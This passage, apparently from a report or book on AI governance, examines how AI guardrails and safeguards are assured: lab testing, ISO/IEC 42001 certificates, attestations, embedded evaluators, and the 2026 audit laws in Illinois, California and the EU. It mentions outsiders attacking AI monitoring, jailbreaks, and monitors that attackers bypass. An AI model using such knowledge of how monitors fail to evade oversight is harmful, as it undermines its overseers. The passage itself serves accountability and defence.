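Commercial laboratories could give buyers the missing numbers. In March 2026 NSS Labs, which tests security products, published guidance on evaluating AI guardrails, with support from F5, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that NSS Labs recommends independent, adversarial tests based on real use. The tests would cover malicious inputs, data that leaves through a system's outputs, and the actions of agents. Buyers should ask vendors who tested a control, how they tested it and under what conditions.

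These are good questions, and a buyer who got answers could fill in most of an evidence record. But all three supporters sell guardrails. They can help decide what the laboratory measures, so they could benefit without falsifying anything. If the tests weight leaked data heavily and false alarms lightly, a strict output filter will do well even if it makes an assistant useless. A vendor who knows the attacks in advance can also train a product to stop exactly those attacks. Neither Knowles nor the laboratory says whether the support included money.

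NSS Labs argues in its paper that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests, a finding that creates demand for testing. The laboratory also describes the market as immature, with inconsistent terminology and demonstrations that often show only narrow successes. That description is plausible, but the laboratory stands to gain if buyers believe it.

Such a laboratory could still be very useful. The university team in the earlier example had no stake in the email filter, but few universities will test every commercial filter every year. A paid laboratory might, and readers can check for bias if it publishes its methods. They would want to know whether it bought the products itself, whether a vendor could block a bad result, whether the attackers adapted to each product, and whether the supporters' products faced the same tests as the others. NSS Labs says it has begun testing what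 it calls AI Protection Systems, and invites people to suggest products. Its announcement contains no results, so it does not yet change the evidence grade of any guardrail.

### What certificates and outside assessors establish

Three claims can be made about a control: that it is installed, that it runs as specified, and that it stops attacks. Each form of outside assurance supports some of these claims better than others.

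**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including leadership, planning, risk management and continual improvement. A certificate shows that the organisation's management system meets the standard's requirements. According to *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), an assessment against the standard does not validate the technical security of the AI system. The email filter's vendor could get a certificate by assigning responsibility for testing, keeping records and reviewing the process each year, and the disguised note about the annual reconciliation would still get through the filter just as easily.

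Surve and colleagues divided the standard into 159 audit questions and added a rating of each practice's maturity. They tried this on an invented company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The company met 89.9 per cent of the requirements assessed, but only 34.3 per cent of the practices that passed also reached the researchers' "High-assurance" category. Under other reasonable definitions of the category, the share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. Because the company is invented, these figures don't show how real certified companies perform, but they illustrate how a long list of passes can include many weak practices. Even this stricter method relies on audit records, and Surve and colleagues say that it does not replace technical security testing.

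The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the AI Controls Matrix, runs a public registry called STAR. At the first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls. At the second, an outside auditor examines them. In one type of audit, called an attestation, an accounting firm gives an opinion on the design of the controls and, in the fuller version, on whether they operated throughout a period of months. If a company requires an employee to approve outgoing messages, the accountant might pick 25 from the past six months and find a logged approval for each. This is good evidence that the rule was in force, but it does not show whether the employee read the messages before approving them.

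*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for third-party assurance. It consists of a responsibility chart, interview questions for everyone from managers to users, a scoring guide and a report template. The assessor examines both how people built the system and what the process produced, including data, models and experimental results. This makes it broader than a pure management audit. For example, an assessor who asked for the filter's test results would discover that the vendor had used only old attacks.

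Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing, and interviewed six experts. They found early evidence that the prototype is usable and identifies problems specific to each system. They did not try to show that a better process leads to better outcomes, which would take long studies in many fields. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a third party could still have a stake in the result.

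Government institutes test controls by attacking them, so their results are evidence of whether a safeguard stops attacks. But they work by agreement with a few leading developers, and a company that has bought an email filter can't ask them to test it.

**Embedded evaluators** are outside assessors who work inside a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring shows what such a person can find. An embedded evaluator could inspect settings that other outsiders never see and repeat a test after each change. How much the public learns will depend on what the evaluator may attack and publish, and on whether the developer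 can end the arrangement after a bad report.

### The audit provisions of 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, SB 315, in July 2026. Its requirement for a yearly outside audit is the first in the United States, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. The Illinois audits start on 1 January 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

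To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to attack a model or a safeguard. But the act requires each developer to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess whether its protective measures work. The auditor can check whether outsiders attacked a developer's classifiers before every release if the developer promised that they would, but a developer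 that promised only an annual review can pass the audit without any attacks on its models or safeguards.

The same applies to the theft of weights. The framework has to describe how the developer secures them, but the developer chooses the standard. Anthropic's current standard does not cover theft by insiders with lasting access to the weights. An auditor could confirm that the company meets it without learning whether such an insider could steal them.

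TechNet, an industry group, objected that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, as CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms can already do the work. Accounting firms do know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures. But there is no agreed standard for how hard testers should have to attack a classifier before an auditor calls it effective, and the act does not supply one.

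Even an audit that involves no attacks could prevent some serious failures, because audits are good at finding controls that someone forgot to switch on. Several 2026 incidents came from configuration errors, and Anthropic's contractor platforms ran for almost a year with their biology filters switched off. An auditor who compared the company's stated safeguards with the settings on each platform might well have noticed.

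California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The senator who wrote it calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments (McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the law does not require developers to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Organizations applying for designation must tell the state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. This could improve testing if the agency insists on adaptive attacks, but the law leaves that choice to the agency.

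A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors, as summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws, with some exceptions for accountants. People can report misconduct by an auditor. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit, so an auditor may still hope for an offer from the client soon afterwards.

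The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* noted that developers report this testing to the EU in their technical documentation. The European Commission can also demand access to such a model and evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Unlike the Illinois audit, a Commission evaluation could produce an attack test that the developer did not choose. But the Commission decides when to use this power, which covers models and does not extend to every filter or approval rule that a customer adds.

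The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor under the accord could do anything from reading policies to commissioning attacks, so the value of an audit depends on what each company tells the auditor to do.

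| Form of assurance | Is the control installed? | Does it run as specified? | Does it stop attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Covers management practices | Covers management practices | Not assessed |
| Cloud Security Alliance questionnaire | On the company's word | On the company's word | Not assessed |
| Cloud Security Alliance attestation | Yes, for the controls examined | Yes, in the fuller version | Not normally assessed |
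| Kim and colleagues' prototype | Yes, from interviews and records | Partly | Only as far as existing test results show |
| Government institutes | Yes, for the safeguards tested | Often | Yes, for the version and attackers tested |
| Embedded evaluators | Could be checked | Could be checked | If the developer lets them attack |
| Illinois audit | Yes, where the framework promises it | Yes, where the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises attack tests |
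| California's two laws | No audit required | No audit required | Depends on the methods the state accepts |
| EU powers | If the Commission investigates | If the Commission investigates | Developers must test; the Commission may |
| White House accord | Depends on the auditor's instructions | Depends on the auditor's instructions | Depends on the auditor's instructions |

### Should test results be public?

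Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to anyone who wants to use it. With ordinary software, the person who finds a flaw can wait to publish it until the vendor has issued an update. Retraining a model may take longer than updating software and may not remove the weakness, and the same text may work on other companies' models. Even publishing only a number, such as the cost of a jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, can help an attacker choose a target.

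The Illinois act lets a developer redact an audit report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report. The act also exempts the auditor's working papers from public-records requests, so a researcher who doubts the findings can't use such a request to see how the auditor reached them.

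Secrecy also keeps the evidence from people who would use it well. Athalye and colleagues could show that seven published defences rested on a flawed test because they could study how each one worked. If the designs had been secret, the claims of robustness might have stood for years. A developer that decides what to redact may be tempted to withhold the worst results, so a control recorded as "independently tested, result withheld" could have failed completely. Anthropic may have had good reasons to redact its caveats about weight security, but outsiders can't check.

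Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the details that buyers need and withholding those that mainly help attackers. Buyers need the threat model, the version tested, the number of attempts, the hours spent and the success rate. These help an attacker much less than the exact wording of a successful attack, which buyers have little use for. The UK's AI Security Institute already publishes how long its experts took to find some jailbreaks without publishing the jailbreaks. Similarly, after a decoy theft, a developer could report how much of the file got out and how soon staff noticed, but not the route. Auditors and government testers could see the withheld details.

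The hardest case is a control that works better when attackers don't know how it works. Secrecy helped the MELON check a little, but attackers still usually got past it. A company that relied on secrecy could not have known that without a test.
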